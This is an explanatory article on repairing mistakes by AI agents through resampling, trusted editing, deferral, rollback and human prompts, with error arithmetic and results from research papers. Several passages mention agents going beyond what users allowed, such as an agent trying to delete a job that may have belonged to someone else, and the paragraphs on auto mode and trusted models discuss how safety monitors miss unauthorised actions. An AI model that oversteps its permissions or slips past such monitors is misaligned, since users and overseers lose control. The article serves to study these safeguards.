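# Resampling, editing and deferral as ways to repair the mistakes of AI agents

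## What does it mean to repair an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. The actions may be tool calls, shell commands, file edits or clicks on a web page. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run parts of their computer systems, often with nobody watching each step. Because agents' actions change things outside the conversation, a mistake can do more damage than a wrong sentence in a chat. For example, an agent may delete the wrong files or pay the same bill twice.

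Some systems therefore put a checker next to the agent. A checker is anything that judges an action or its result, such as a test suite, a model trained to score answers, or another language model. When the checker flags an action as suspicious, the system can draw another action from the same model (resampling), have a second model rewrite the flagged one (editing), or leave the decision to that second model (deferral), among other options. This is meant to replace wrong actions with right ones, but it can also do the opposite, because checkers flag right actions too and a replacement can be worse than the original.

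### A customer with two phone lines

A phone company uses an agent for customer service. A customer has two lines on her account, her own and her son's. Before a trip abroad, she asks for data roaming on her own phone and gives its number. The agent fetches the account record, which lists both numbers with an internal code for each line. To enable roaming, it has to call a tool with the code for her line, but it puts in the code for her son's.

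The customer is fictitious, but agents do make this error. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, and they use roaming on the wrong line to illustrate why such errors are hard to notice: the tool returns a success message. The line exists and the code is valid, so the company's software does exactly what the call asked for. Their collection has 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, and in 17 of them the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong line. (The researchers chose errors so as to cover different kinds, so this is no estimate of how often agents make them.)

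An agent's trajectory is easy to confuse with the environment state. The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that follow them. The environment state is the current condition of whatever the agent acts on, in this case which lines have roaming in the company's database. If the agent ends with "Roaming is now active on your phone", that sentence is part of the trajectory, but roaming may still be off in the database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which is judged by whether the reservation exists rather than by whether the agent says it booked the flight.

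### Between proposal and execution

A language model only writes out the call. A program around it, the agent harness, runs the call and passes the result back. Until the harness runs it, the call is only text and has changed nothing. A mistake is easiest to repair at this point, because the system can discard the proposed call and lose only a little computing time. Once the harness has run the call, the son's line has roaming and somebody has to undo the change.

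Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Before a risky action runs, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to allow it. Harmless operations such as reading a file skip the check. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, adding the slower pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of unauthorised actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed.

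A false alarm is a correct action that the checker flags, and a false pass is a wrong action that it accepts. Making a checker stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false alarms.

A checker like this one would probably not catch the roaming mistake. It looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, and enabling roaming is an ordinary action that the customer asked for. Anthropic also hides tool outputs from the checker, so that hostile text on a web page cannot influence its verdict. But the account record, which links the customer's number to the code of her line, is a tool output, so the checker has nothing to compare the code with. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback, noting that if the user never named a particular job, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

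### What the system can do with the flagged call

Suppose the phone company's checker does read the account record and flags the call. The call may still be right, and the system has no confirmation either way.

It can execute the call anyway. This is the best choice after a false alarm, and it may be a sensible default for actions whose mistakes do little harm when the checker often raises false alarms. Here, executing the call gives the son roaming and leaves his mother without data abroad.

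With resampling, the harness puts the same model in the same situation again, without showing it the earlier attempt, and draws a new action. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the new call may contain the right code or the wrong one again.

Revision means showing the model its earlier attempt, with or without criticism, and asking for a corrected one. The result depends heavily on the criticism. "This code does not belong to the number the customer gave" gives the model information that a fresh draw would not. A bare "are you sure?" mostly pushes the model to change something, which is a mistake if the attempt was right. Auto mode uses a form of revision in which a blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way.

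In trusted editing, a second model, which the operators trust more but which is often less able, rewrites the flagged call. In the example, it would replace the code and leave the rest alone. Deferral also uses a second model, but the system discards the call first and lets that model decide what to do. That model might enable roaming on the right line, fetch the account record again or ask the customer a question. Because an editor works from the agent's proposal, it can keep the good parts but can also repeat the agent's misreading. Deferral avoids that risk but loses any good work in the proposal.

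Rollback restores the agent's context and environment to an earlier state and continues from there. It suits mistakes made before the flagged action. For example, the agent may have misread the record three steps ago and noted that the customer's phone was the second line. Every new sample of the roaming call would then start from that note, so the system has to return to a point before the agent wrote it. If the call has already run, rollback must also switch the son's roaming off, but this won't erase any charges he has already run up.

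Finally, the system can ask a person. The customer knows which phone is hers and can answer in seconds. Asking people to approve actions one by one works much less well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 13.6% of cases, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

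Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own code. The result is also about yes-or-no prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people do pay attention when the question deserves it. "Which of these two numbers is the phone you are taking with you?" deserves it more than "Allow roaming on line 2?", which is closer to the prompts that everyone clicks through.

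In their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat problem solving as a series of decisions under uncertainty and give a similar list of options: commit, verify, branch, roll back or abstain. In their idealised scheme, the system picks the option with the lowest expected loss, given what it believes about the state of the task. They acknowledge that current models do not compute such a belief. The scheme is still useful because it shows that the choice depends on how likely the action is to be wrong and how bad each outcome would be. For example, a one-in-ten chance of choosing the wrong roaming setting may be worth taking, but not a one-in-ten chance of deleting the customer database.

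### Honest mistakes, stray and recurring

The roaming call is an honest mistake, meaning a wrong action that comes from misunderstanding, missing information or limited skill rather than from an aim opposed to the user's. Anthropic uses the phrase more narrowly. It lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: the agent makes an honest mistake, it is overeager, it follows hidden instructions from an attacker, or it pursues a goal of its own. In this list, an honest mistake means that the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. Under the wider definition, the overeager agent is usually making an honest mistake too, about what it has permission to do.

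A case from Anthropic's incident log resembles the roaming example. A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else.

Repair depends heavily on whether the model would make the same mistake again. A stray mistake is one that the same model would usually not repeat in the same situation. If the agent picks the right line in nine draws out of ten and this was the tenth, almost any second attempt will fix the mistake. A recurring mistake appears in most or all draws. For example, the company's records might list the son's line first and label it "primary", and the model might take "primary" to mean the customer's own phone. It would then make the same mistake on the next draw.

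The distinction has a basis in statistics. Cai and colleagues split the error of a problem-solving system into a systematic part, which stays the same from sample to sample, a stochastic part, which varies, and noise that nothing removes. More samples can reduce the stochastic part but not the systematic part. The exact formula holds for numerical answers scored by squared error. Only the qualitative result, which is what matters here, applies to a choice between two phone lines.

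Nobody can tell from a single flagged call whether a mistake is stray or recurring, and many mistakes fall in between, as when a model goes wrong in four draws out of ten. Several draws give a better idea. Even then, Cai and colleagues warn that the same pattern of failure can have different causes, and they offer their table of failures and matching remedies as a hypothesis for others to test. Sometimes the model also cannot be reliably right. If the customer had written only "my phone", and nothing in the record showed which line was hers, the draws might split evenly between the two lines. Any correct draws would be right by luck, so somebody would have to ask her which line she meant.

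### What agents get wrong

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, examined 170 failed runs by hand. They identified the critical failure in each run, which is the earliest error from which the agent did not recover, and sorted these failures into nine kinds. Added together, their figures show that about 30% were misreadings of a tool's output and about 25% were failures to follow an instruction or an agreed plan. Requests that lacked necessary detail made up 12%, and invented or dropped information made up 10%. In 8%, the agent misunderstood the goal and planned for the wrong thing. The remaining kinds were mostly obstacles outside the agent's reasoning, such as a blocked website, a missing tool or a lost connection.

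Only one of the 170 was an invalid tool call, with a missing argument or a malformed value. This is probably partly because of how the researchers counted. A malformed call returns an error message, the agent tries again, and the failure is no longer critical. A survey respondent in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between syntactic failures, which break a format and tend to show up when the program runs, and semantic failures, where the output is valid in form but wrong for the task. The roaming call is semantic, and Barke and colleagues would most likely classify it as a misread tool output. A checker that only tests whether calls are well formed would accept it.

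The mix of errors varies with the task. Among 39 failed runs in a simulated shop's customer service, a third failed because information from the user was missing. Among 44 runs on open-ended web and file tasks, none failed for that reason, and a fifth ended when the agent hit a safety rule or an access restriction. The shop's agent ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, so these shares are better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how common each is today.

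*AgentDebug* (2026) classifies errors by where they arise: in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the system around the agent. The same wrong roaming call could come from several of these. The agent may have lost the customer's number in a long conversation, which is a memory failure, or it may have known the right line but written the wrong code, which is an action failure. Resampling might correct the code, but it will help much less if the number has dropped out of the context.

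*AgentDebug* also stresses that one root error can spread through the decisions that follow. Dokme and colleagues saw this with roaming mistakes, after which some models went on to buy data for the wrong line. If the checker flags only the data purchase, it has caught a consequence of the mistake, and replacing the purchase does not correct the roaming setting.

### Trusted and accurate are different things

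The words "trusted" and "untrusted" come from research on guarding against a model that may act against its operators, where resampling an action serves partly to provide evidence of intent. In that research, a trusted model is one that is unlikely to act against the user, but it is not necessarily skilled. It is often the smaller or older of the two models, and it may know less about phone contracts, lose track of long conversations sooner and misread more account records.

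Suppose the phone company's agent picks the right line in 95 of 100 such requests and the trusted model in 80, and all their errors are unintentional. If the company hands every request to the trusted model, the number of wrong lines rises from 5 to 20. Handing over only the flagged requests could still help, since the agent does worse on those than on the rest. That depends on how often the trusted model corrects a wrong choice and how often it changes a right choice to a wrong one.

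Models that no one suspects of bad intentions can differ greatly in skill. Dokme and colleagues placed twelve models in the situation just after another agent's error and gave them a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. On the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 16, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10, and Qwen3-235B, which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model, corrected 1. These are single runs, and repairing a change that has already gone through is harder than choosing correctly in the first place. Still, an operator who chose the second model only for its good intentions could have picked any of the three.

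A second model can also make the same mistake as the first, a risk Cai and colleagues note for agents whose errors are correlated. If the label "primary" misleads the agent, it may well mislead the trusted model too. Even an honest second model will enable roaming on the son's phone if it reads the record the same way.

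## When does a repair step reduce the total number of errors?

Suppose the phone company has a model rewrite every call that its checker flags. This reduces the total number of errors only if the rewrites correct more calls than they spoil. Whether they do depends heavily on how often the agent was wrong before the rewrites, so a repair step that helps a mediocre agent can harm a good one.

### Counting corrections and corruptions

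Let e be the agent's error rate, the share of its actions that are wrong. The checker flags a share s of the wrong actions and a share f of the right ones. The repair step turns a share c (the correction rate) of the flagged wrong actions into right ones, and a share g (the corruption rate) of the flagged right actions into wrong ones.

Averaged over all actions, repair removes e·s·c errors and adds (1 − e)·f·g. The error rate after repair is therefore

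e − e·s·c + (1 − e)·f·g

and repair helps when e·s·c is larger than (1 − e)·f·g.

For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 50 of them are wrong. The checker flags 40 of the wrong actions (s = 80%) and 95 of the 950 right ones (f = 10%). If repair corrects half of the flagged wrong actions, it removes 20 errors. If it also corrupts 10% of the flagged right actions, it adds 9.5 errors, and the total falls from 50 to about 40. If it corrupts 25% of them, it adds almost 24, and the total rises to about 54. Repair breaks even at a corruption rate of 20/95, or about 21%.

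This checker is fairly good, since it is eight times as likely to flag a wrong action as a right one. Even so, 95 of the 135 actions it flags for repair are right, because the agent takes 19 right actions for every wrong one. Halving these false alarms would double the break-even corruption rate to 42%, whereas catching all 50 wrong actions would raise it only to 26%.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If some are much worse than others, the operator can weight each correction and corruption by the severity of the error it removes or introduces before comparing them.

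*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the identity for the simpler case in which every output goes through the repair step, so that s and f are both 1. Repair then helps only if c is greater than g times (1 − e)/e. This multiplier is 3 for an agent that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, even a repair step that corrects every error increases the total number of errors if it corrupts more than one right output in 19. The main reason to have a checker is that it lowers this multiplier, in the example from 19 to about 2.4.

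The identity is arithmetic, so it always holds for the outputs that were counted. The same rates may not hold on new tasks, and Reitich found cases in which they did not.

### Better agents are harder to improve

Suppose the agent improves while the checker and the repair step stay the same, with c at 50% and g at 10%.

| Wrong actions per 1,000 | Wrong actions flagged | Right actions flagged | Errors after repair | Break-even g |
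|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 128 | 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 69 | 44% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 40 | 21% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 22 | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 16 | 4% |

This repair step reduces the total number of errors only when the agent's error rate is above about 2.4%. It helps at 200 errors per 1,000 actions, but at 10 it raises the total by more than half. An operator who installed it for an older agent and then upgraded to a better one could drop below the threshold without noticing, because the repair step itself would not have changed.

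*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect in models that revise their own answers. The effect matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly, so many of the answers they revise could change from right to wrong.

A correction rate of 50% may also be too high. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors after detailed feedback, OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%, and every model except Opus corrected less than 60%. In the 1,000-action example, the break-even corruption rate would be 28% at a correction rate of 65%, and 8% at a correction rate of 19%. Models would probably correct fewer errors if they received only a flag instead of detailed feedback.

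The correction rate might even fall as agents improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but "deeper" ones, such as setting up the problem wrongly, which they find harder to correct. In its data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reflection, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and did not improve after that. If this holds generally, the ratio of c to g falls as agents improve, even though better agents need a higher ratio for repair to reduce their errors.

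But the evidence for this is weak. The comparison covers only a few older models, and *CCTU* partly contradicts the claim, since Opus 4.6 both did well on the tasks and was the best at correcting its errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 53% there despite a low overall score. The effect of the error rate in the table is certain because it follows from arithmetic, but any further effect through the correction rate is still a guess.

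### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested what happens when an accurate checker interrupts an agent. Their checker, or critic, is a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that predicts whether a run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded. A sensible step in a failed run would therefore be labelled "failure", so the critic learned to recognise runs that were going badly, which is not quite the same as recognising wrong actions.

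The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random example from a failed run than to a random example from a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,372 test examples came from only 21 tasks, so the figure is less certain than it would be with 1,372 independent examples. AUROC measures only how well the critic separates failures from successes, which affects s and f. It does not measure c or g, which depend on what the agent does after an interruption.

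The researchers tested two interventions, both triggered when the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%. In "rollback", the system went back one action and let the agent try again. In "append", it executed the action but added a warning that the run was likely to fail and a request to reconsider. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities calibrated to match how often runs failed, making four variants.

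The experiments covered three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has varied tasks for a general assistant, and ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. The table shows each agent's success rate in percent without the critic, followed by the range across the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA (100 tasks) | GAIA (30 tasks) | ALFWorld (202 tasks) |
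|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7 to 54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9 to 14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9 to 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7 to 70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3 to 31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4 to 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7 to 38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2 to 16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 to 16.6 |

No variant raised any agent's success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even under the mildest variant. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with the uncalibrated append intervention. It is statistically significant (p = 0.014) but close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect, and it is reported as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

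The harm came at the start of runs. In every case where an agent succeeded alone and failed with the critic, it would have had the right answer within its first steps. For instance, Qwen-3-8B immediately identified Laurie Metcalf as the "Roseanne" star who appears in "Scream 2". The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%. Part of its collapse therefore comes from the step limit, and a higher limit might have reduced it.

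Several follow-up experiments suggest that a better critic would not have prevented this. On HotPotQA with Qwen-3-8B, the researchers tried six thresholds for intervening, and the best still left the agent 3 points below its success rate without the critic. Interrupting at random, about as often as the critic did, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its standard threshold. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one. The researchers also calculated that a perfect critic, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success by 4 to 8 points. The gain was limited because the agents often failed again after the interruption.

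More detailed feedback did not reliably help either. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B from 50% to 54%, still below its 57% without the critic, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1 from 37% to 25%.

These results cover only one small family of critics and two crude interventions, neither of which gave the agent information about what was wrong. A critic that could identify a wrong phone line, for example, might do much better. Still, the results show that an intervention won't necessarily help just because the critic has a high AUROC.

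### Testing a repair step on fifty tasks

Vasudev and colleagues suggest running a small pilot before switching on any such intervention. The operator runs the agent on about 50 tasks with and without the critic and measures three quantities: the share p of runs that fail without the critic, the share r of those failures that become successes with it (recoveries), and the share d of successes that become failures (disruptions). The success rate changes by p·r − (1 − p)·d, so the critic helps if

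p > d/(r + d).

This is the same identity as before, applied to whole runs. The recovery rate r corresponds to s·c, because it combines the chance that the critic flags a failing run with the chance that the intervention rescues it, and d corresponds to f·g. In the 1,000-action example, s·c = 40% and f·g = 1%, which gives a threshold of 2.4%, matching the turning point in the earlier table.

For example, in one set of runs on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 of 100 questions without the critic. With the critic, 7 of those failures became successes and 11 of the 58 successes became failures. The share of failures repaired, r, is therefore about 17%, and the share of successes broken, d, is about 19%, which puts the threshold at 53%. The agent's 42% failure rate is below that threshold, and the critic lowered its success rate by 4 percentage points.

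In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, an agent using Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. With r at about 12% and d at about 56%, the threshold was 82%. The failure rate was above it, so the test predicted a gain, and the full run on 202 tasks showed one.

The researchers also write that recoveries outnumbered disruptions wherever the critic helped, and express this as d/r < 1. That inequality holds for the counts but not for the rates. In the pilot, the disruption rate d was more than four times the recovery rate r. The critic still helped because there were far more failures than successes. Out of 1,000 such runs, it would recover about 107 failures and disrupt about 60 successes. An operator who compared the two rates directly would have rejected an intervention that passes the test.

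Qwen-3-8B's baseline success rate also differed between the two runs, at 10.7% on the pilot tasks and 5.8% on the full set. Combining the pilot's r and d with the full run's failure rate gives a predicted gain of about 8 points. The best variant gained 2.8 points, so the test correctly predicted an improvement but greatly overestimated its size. This is not surprising, because the pilot had only about five successes in each pass through its 50 tasks, far too few for a good estimate of how often the critic ruins a success.

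Some of the measured recoveries and disruptions may not have been caused by the critic, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Without any critic, GLM-4.7 solved 13 of the 30 GAIA tasks with one random seed and 7 with another, so at least six tasks changed outcome by chance. Such changes inflate both r and d but tend to cancel out in the overall success rate, which is therefore more reliable.

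An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a clear gain, but no variant improved that agent on either benchmark. The counts may measure something other than recoveries and disruptions, which is another reason to rely on the success rates.

A pilot of 50 tasks is still worth running, because it would almost certainly reveal a loss of 26 points and takes little effort compared with the harm of deploying a bad repair step. But it can't confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points. If the operator only wants to know whether the critic helped on the pilot tasks, comparing the two success rates gives the same answer as the formula. Separating r from d is mainly useful for deciding what to fix, for instance by forbidding interruptions in the first two steps, as the researchers recommend.

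### Repairing every output again and again

Some systems skip the checker and have a model revise every output several times, on the assumption that more revision means better results. If c and g stay the same from round to round, the outcome is easy to calculate. Each output is either right or wrong. In each round, a share g of the right outputs becomes wrong and a share c of the wrong outputs becomes right. If a is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy after it is

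a·(1 − g) + (1 − a)·c.

Repeated revision moves accuracy towards c/(c + g), where c is the fraction of wrong answers that each round corrects and g is the fraction of right answers that it corrupts. At that accuracy, each round corrupts as many answers as it corrects. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. With c = 0.4 and g = 0.05, it is 89%. An agent that starts at 60% rises to 73% after one round and 80% after two. An agent that starts at 95% falls to 92%, then to 91%, and keeps falling towards 89%, so it would have done better with no revision.

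Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this two-state chain and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. They had each model revise its answers five times by asking it the question again. A curve calculated from a single round of revision closely matched the measured accuracy, and the final accuracy was the same when the researchers changed the starting accuracy. They call the limiting accuracy an upper bound, which is right for a model that starts below it, but a model that starts above it gets less accurate until it reaches that limit.

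The rates are not always constant, because easy mistakes tend to be corrected in the early rounds and those that remain are harder to correct. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. The model's correction rate fell from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 87.5% over five rounds, whereas the chain predicts about 94% from the first-round rates.

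Repeated revision can also lose a correct answer that the model has already found. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced models to revise programs three times, even if the programs were already correct. In one condition, 82% of the programs were correct after the first revision but only 67% after the second, while the share that had been correct at some point rose to 85%. The second revision therefore broke at least 18% of the programs that were correct after the first. Saving the earlier version would have avoided this loss if the system could tell which version was correct.

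### Deciding when to stop

Wu and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a stopping rule called VRR-Stop (VRR stands for verify, repair, repeat). The system keeps an estimate b of the probability that the current output is right. Another repair is expected to change that probability by (1 − b)·c − b·g. This change is positive only when b is below c/(c + g), the limit of the two-state chain, so the system repairs each output while its b is below that threshold and otherwise leaves it alone.

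In the 1,000-action example, 95 of the 135 flagged actions are right, so a flagged action has a 70% chance of being right. With c = 50% and g = 10%, the threshold is 83%, so the system should repair the action. With g = 25%, the threshold is 67%, so the system should leave the flagged action alone.

A second check can change that decision. Suppose the checker looks at all 135 flagged actions again and its errors are independent of those it made the first time. It would flag 32 of the 40 wrong actions and about 10 of the 95 right ones. An action with two flags has only a 23% chance of being right, so repairing it is worthwhile at either corruption rate. With g = 25%, repairing only the actions with two flags would reduce the total from 50 errors to about 36, while repairing after a single flag would raise it to 54. In practice, a language model that misreads an account record once will often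 misread it again, so the second flag is usually weaker evidence than this.

VRR-Stop works the same way but collects eight votes from the checker in each round and updates b by Bayes' rule. After a repair, it adjusts b for the chance that the repair corrected or corrupted the output, then collects new votes. These updates require four rates: how often the checker accepts a wrong output, how often it rejects a right one, and the repair step's c and g. VRR-Stop estimates c and g from up to 300 examples with known answers, and the checker's two rates from the pattern of repeated votes, without known answers.

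In their main tests, the researchers deliberately made repair harder by altering numbers or conditions in the repairing model's copy of the problem, while the checker saw the original. Repair turned 79% of right answers into wrong ones in the first round with Qwen2.5-3B, and over 90% with some other models. The table gives the percentage of correct final outputs in four settings, including one with single tool calls. In all four, the same model wrote and judged the outputs.

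| Setting | No repair | Five rounds for every output | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics, altered problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Mathematics, altered problem, Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Single tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

Compared with no repair, the stopping rule gained 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Wu and colleagues emphasise its gain of 60.6 points compared with five fixed rounds, from 11.6% to 72.2%. That comparison is less fair, because no sensible operator would run five rounds of a repair step that ruins most right answers. The rule's achievement in this setting was learning to leave most outputs alone, with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. When repair was safe, stopping early scored 3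 points lower than five full rounds.

The Llama-3-8B result shows how the rule can fail. As a judge, that model accepted 36% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones, so its votes barely distinguished the two. The estimation procedure put the share of right answers it rejected at only 8%, but the true figure was 61%. Each rejection therefore looked like strong evidence of a mistake, and the system sent right answers to a repair step that corrupted nearly all of them. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 examples to 8% with 300.

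For such cases, the researchers propose VRR-Guard, a cruder rule that keeps the original output unless a revised version gets at least five more of the eight votes than the original. The rule needs no estimates of c and g. Its results stayed close to those of no repair in all the settings tested, but it achieved only about half of the available gain when repair was safe. The researchers recommend first checking the judge against a small set of known answers, and using VRR-Guard if the judge accepts right and wrong outputs about equally often.

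VRR-Stop also estimates the effect of only the next repair, using rates measured in the first round. In another test, the researchers gave the model too little room to finish its initial answers, then altered the problem from the third round on. Repair first raised accuracy from 45% to 87% by completing the answers, then lowered it to 12%. VRR-Stop ended at 69%, avoiding the worst of the drop but missing the peak, because its first-round estimates did not show that the repair step was about to change.

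## When does drawing a second action remove a mistake?

Resampling is the simplest repair step because it needs no second model and no critique. A new draw can fix a mistake or replace a correct action with a wrong one, and how often it does each depends on the model's error rate in that situation.

### Why the second draw can differ

A language model writes a tool call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

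Suppose the phone company's agent gives the code of the customer's line a probability of 90% and the code of her son's line 10%. At temperature 1, one draw in ten is wrong. At temperature 0.5, about 1% of draws are wrong, and at temperature 2, 25% are. But if the agent had preferred the son's line by the same margin, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would make it wrong in 99% of draws.

A redraw at temperature zero sometimes returns a different call, even though the software always picks the most likely token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and that the size of this batch can change how the hardware carries out the calculation, so that rounding shifts the probabilities slightly. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2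 and 0.8.

An agent's environment can also vary between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on desktop tasks at temperature zero, with software that removes the batch effect. One model, UI-TARS-1.5, still solved 29% of tasks in an average run but only 20.5% in all three runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the simulated computer.

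### What the checker has to know

Let e be the probability that the model is wrong in a given situation. A fresh draw is wrong with the same probability e, whatever the first draw was. The correction rate is therefore 1 − e and the corruption rate is e. If the checker flags a share s of the wrong actions and a share f of the right ones, a redraw lowers the error rate by

e·(1 − e)·(s − f).

If the checker flags right and wrong actions equally often (s = f), redrawing changes nothing on average. Any checker that flags wrong actions more often than right ones makes redrawing reduce mistakes on average. This makes resampling safer than a repair step with a fixed corruption rate. For an agent with 10 wrong actions per 1,000, the repair step in the earlier table raised the total to 16. A redraw with the same checker would instead lower the 10 to about 3, if the agent has the same 1% chance of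 error in every situation.

However, s and f have to differ within a situation. Imagine a checker that flags every action on difficult steps and none on easy ones. Most of the actions it flags may be wrong, so it looks accurate, but a fresh draw on a difficult step is just as likely to be wrong as the action it replaces. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained to recognise failing runs may have had this problem, which would help explain why going back one action and trying again did so little good. (Their interruptions also cost the agent steps, which the formula ignores.)

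### Easy steps and hard steps

The term e·(1 − e) is largest when the model is wrong half the time and close to zero when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Redraws can therefore help two agents with the same overall error rate by very different amounts.

Suppose 90% of an agent's steps are easy, with a 2% chance of error, and 10% are hard, with an 80% chance. Overall, 9.8% of its actions are wrong. A perfect checker flags every wrong action and no right one, and the system redraws until an action passes or the draws run out. The table shows the percentage of actions still wrong at the end. The second column treats the draws as independent by giving every step the same 9.8% chance of error.

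| Draws in all | Same error rate on every step | Hard steps fail 80% of the time | Hard steps always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 1.1 | 10.0 |

Out of 1,000 actions, 98 are wrong, and 80 of these come from hard steps. One redraw corrects nearly all of the 18 mistakes on easy steps but only 16 of the 80 on hard steps. Overall, it corrects 34% of the mistakes, compared with the 90% expected under the independence assumption. If the hard steps fail every time, redrawing can correct only the mistakes on easy steps, however many times it is repeated.

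The next redraw does worse, correcting only about 20% of the remaining mistakes, because over 99% of the actions that are wrong twice come from hard steps. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general rule that a problem the model solves with probability p remains unsolved after n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The problems still unsolved are therefore increasingly those with a small p, and each further draw is less likely to solve them.

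Statisticians summarise this spread with the intraclass correlation ρ, here the correlation between whether one draw is wrong and whether another draw from the same situation is wrong. It is 0 if every situation has the same error rate and 1 if the model is either always right or always wrong in each. With a perfect checker and an overall error rate e, the correction rate of one redraw is

c = (1 − e)·(1 − ρ).

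In the example, ρ is 0.62, which again gives 34%. The failures are correlated because the draws start from the same situation, not because one draw influences another.

### How strongly draws fail together

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from models such as Llama 3. The share of problems with at least one right solution kept rising as the number of samples grew over several orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derived the shape of this rise from the spread of success rates across problems. The share keeps rising because extra samples solve problems that the model rarely gets right, long after the easy ones are solved, not because the model becomes more able.

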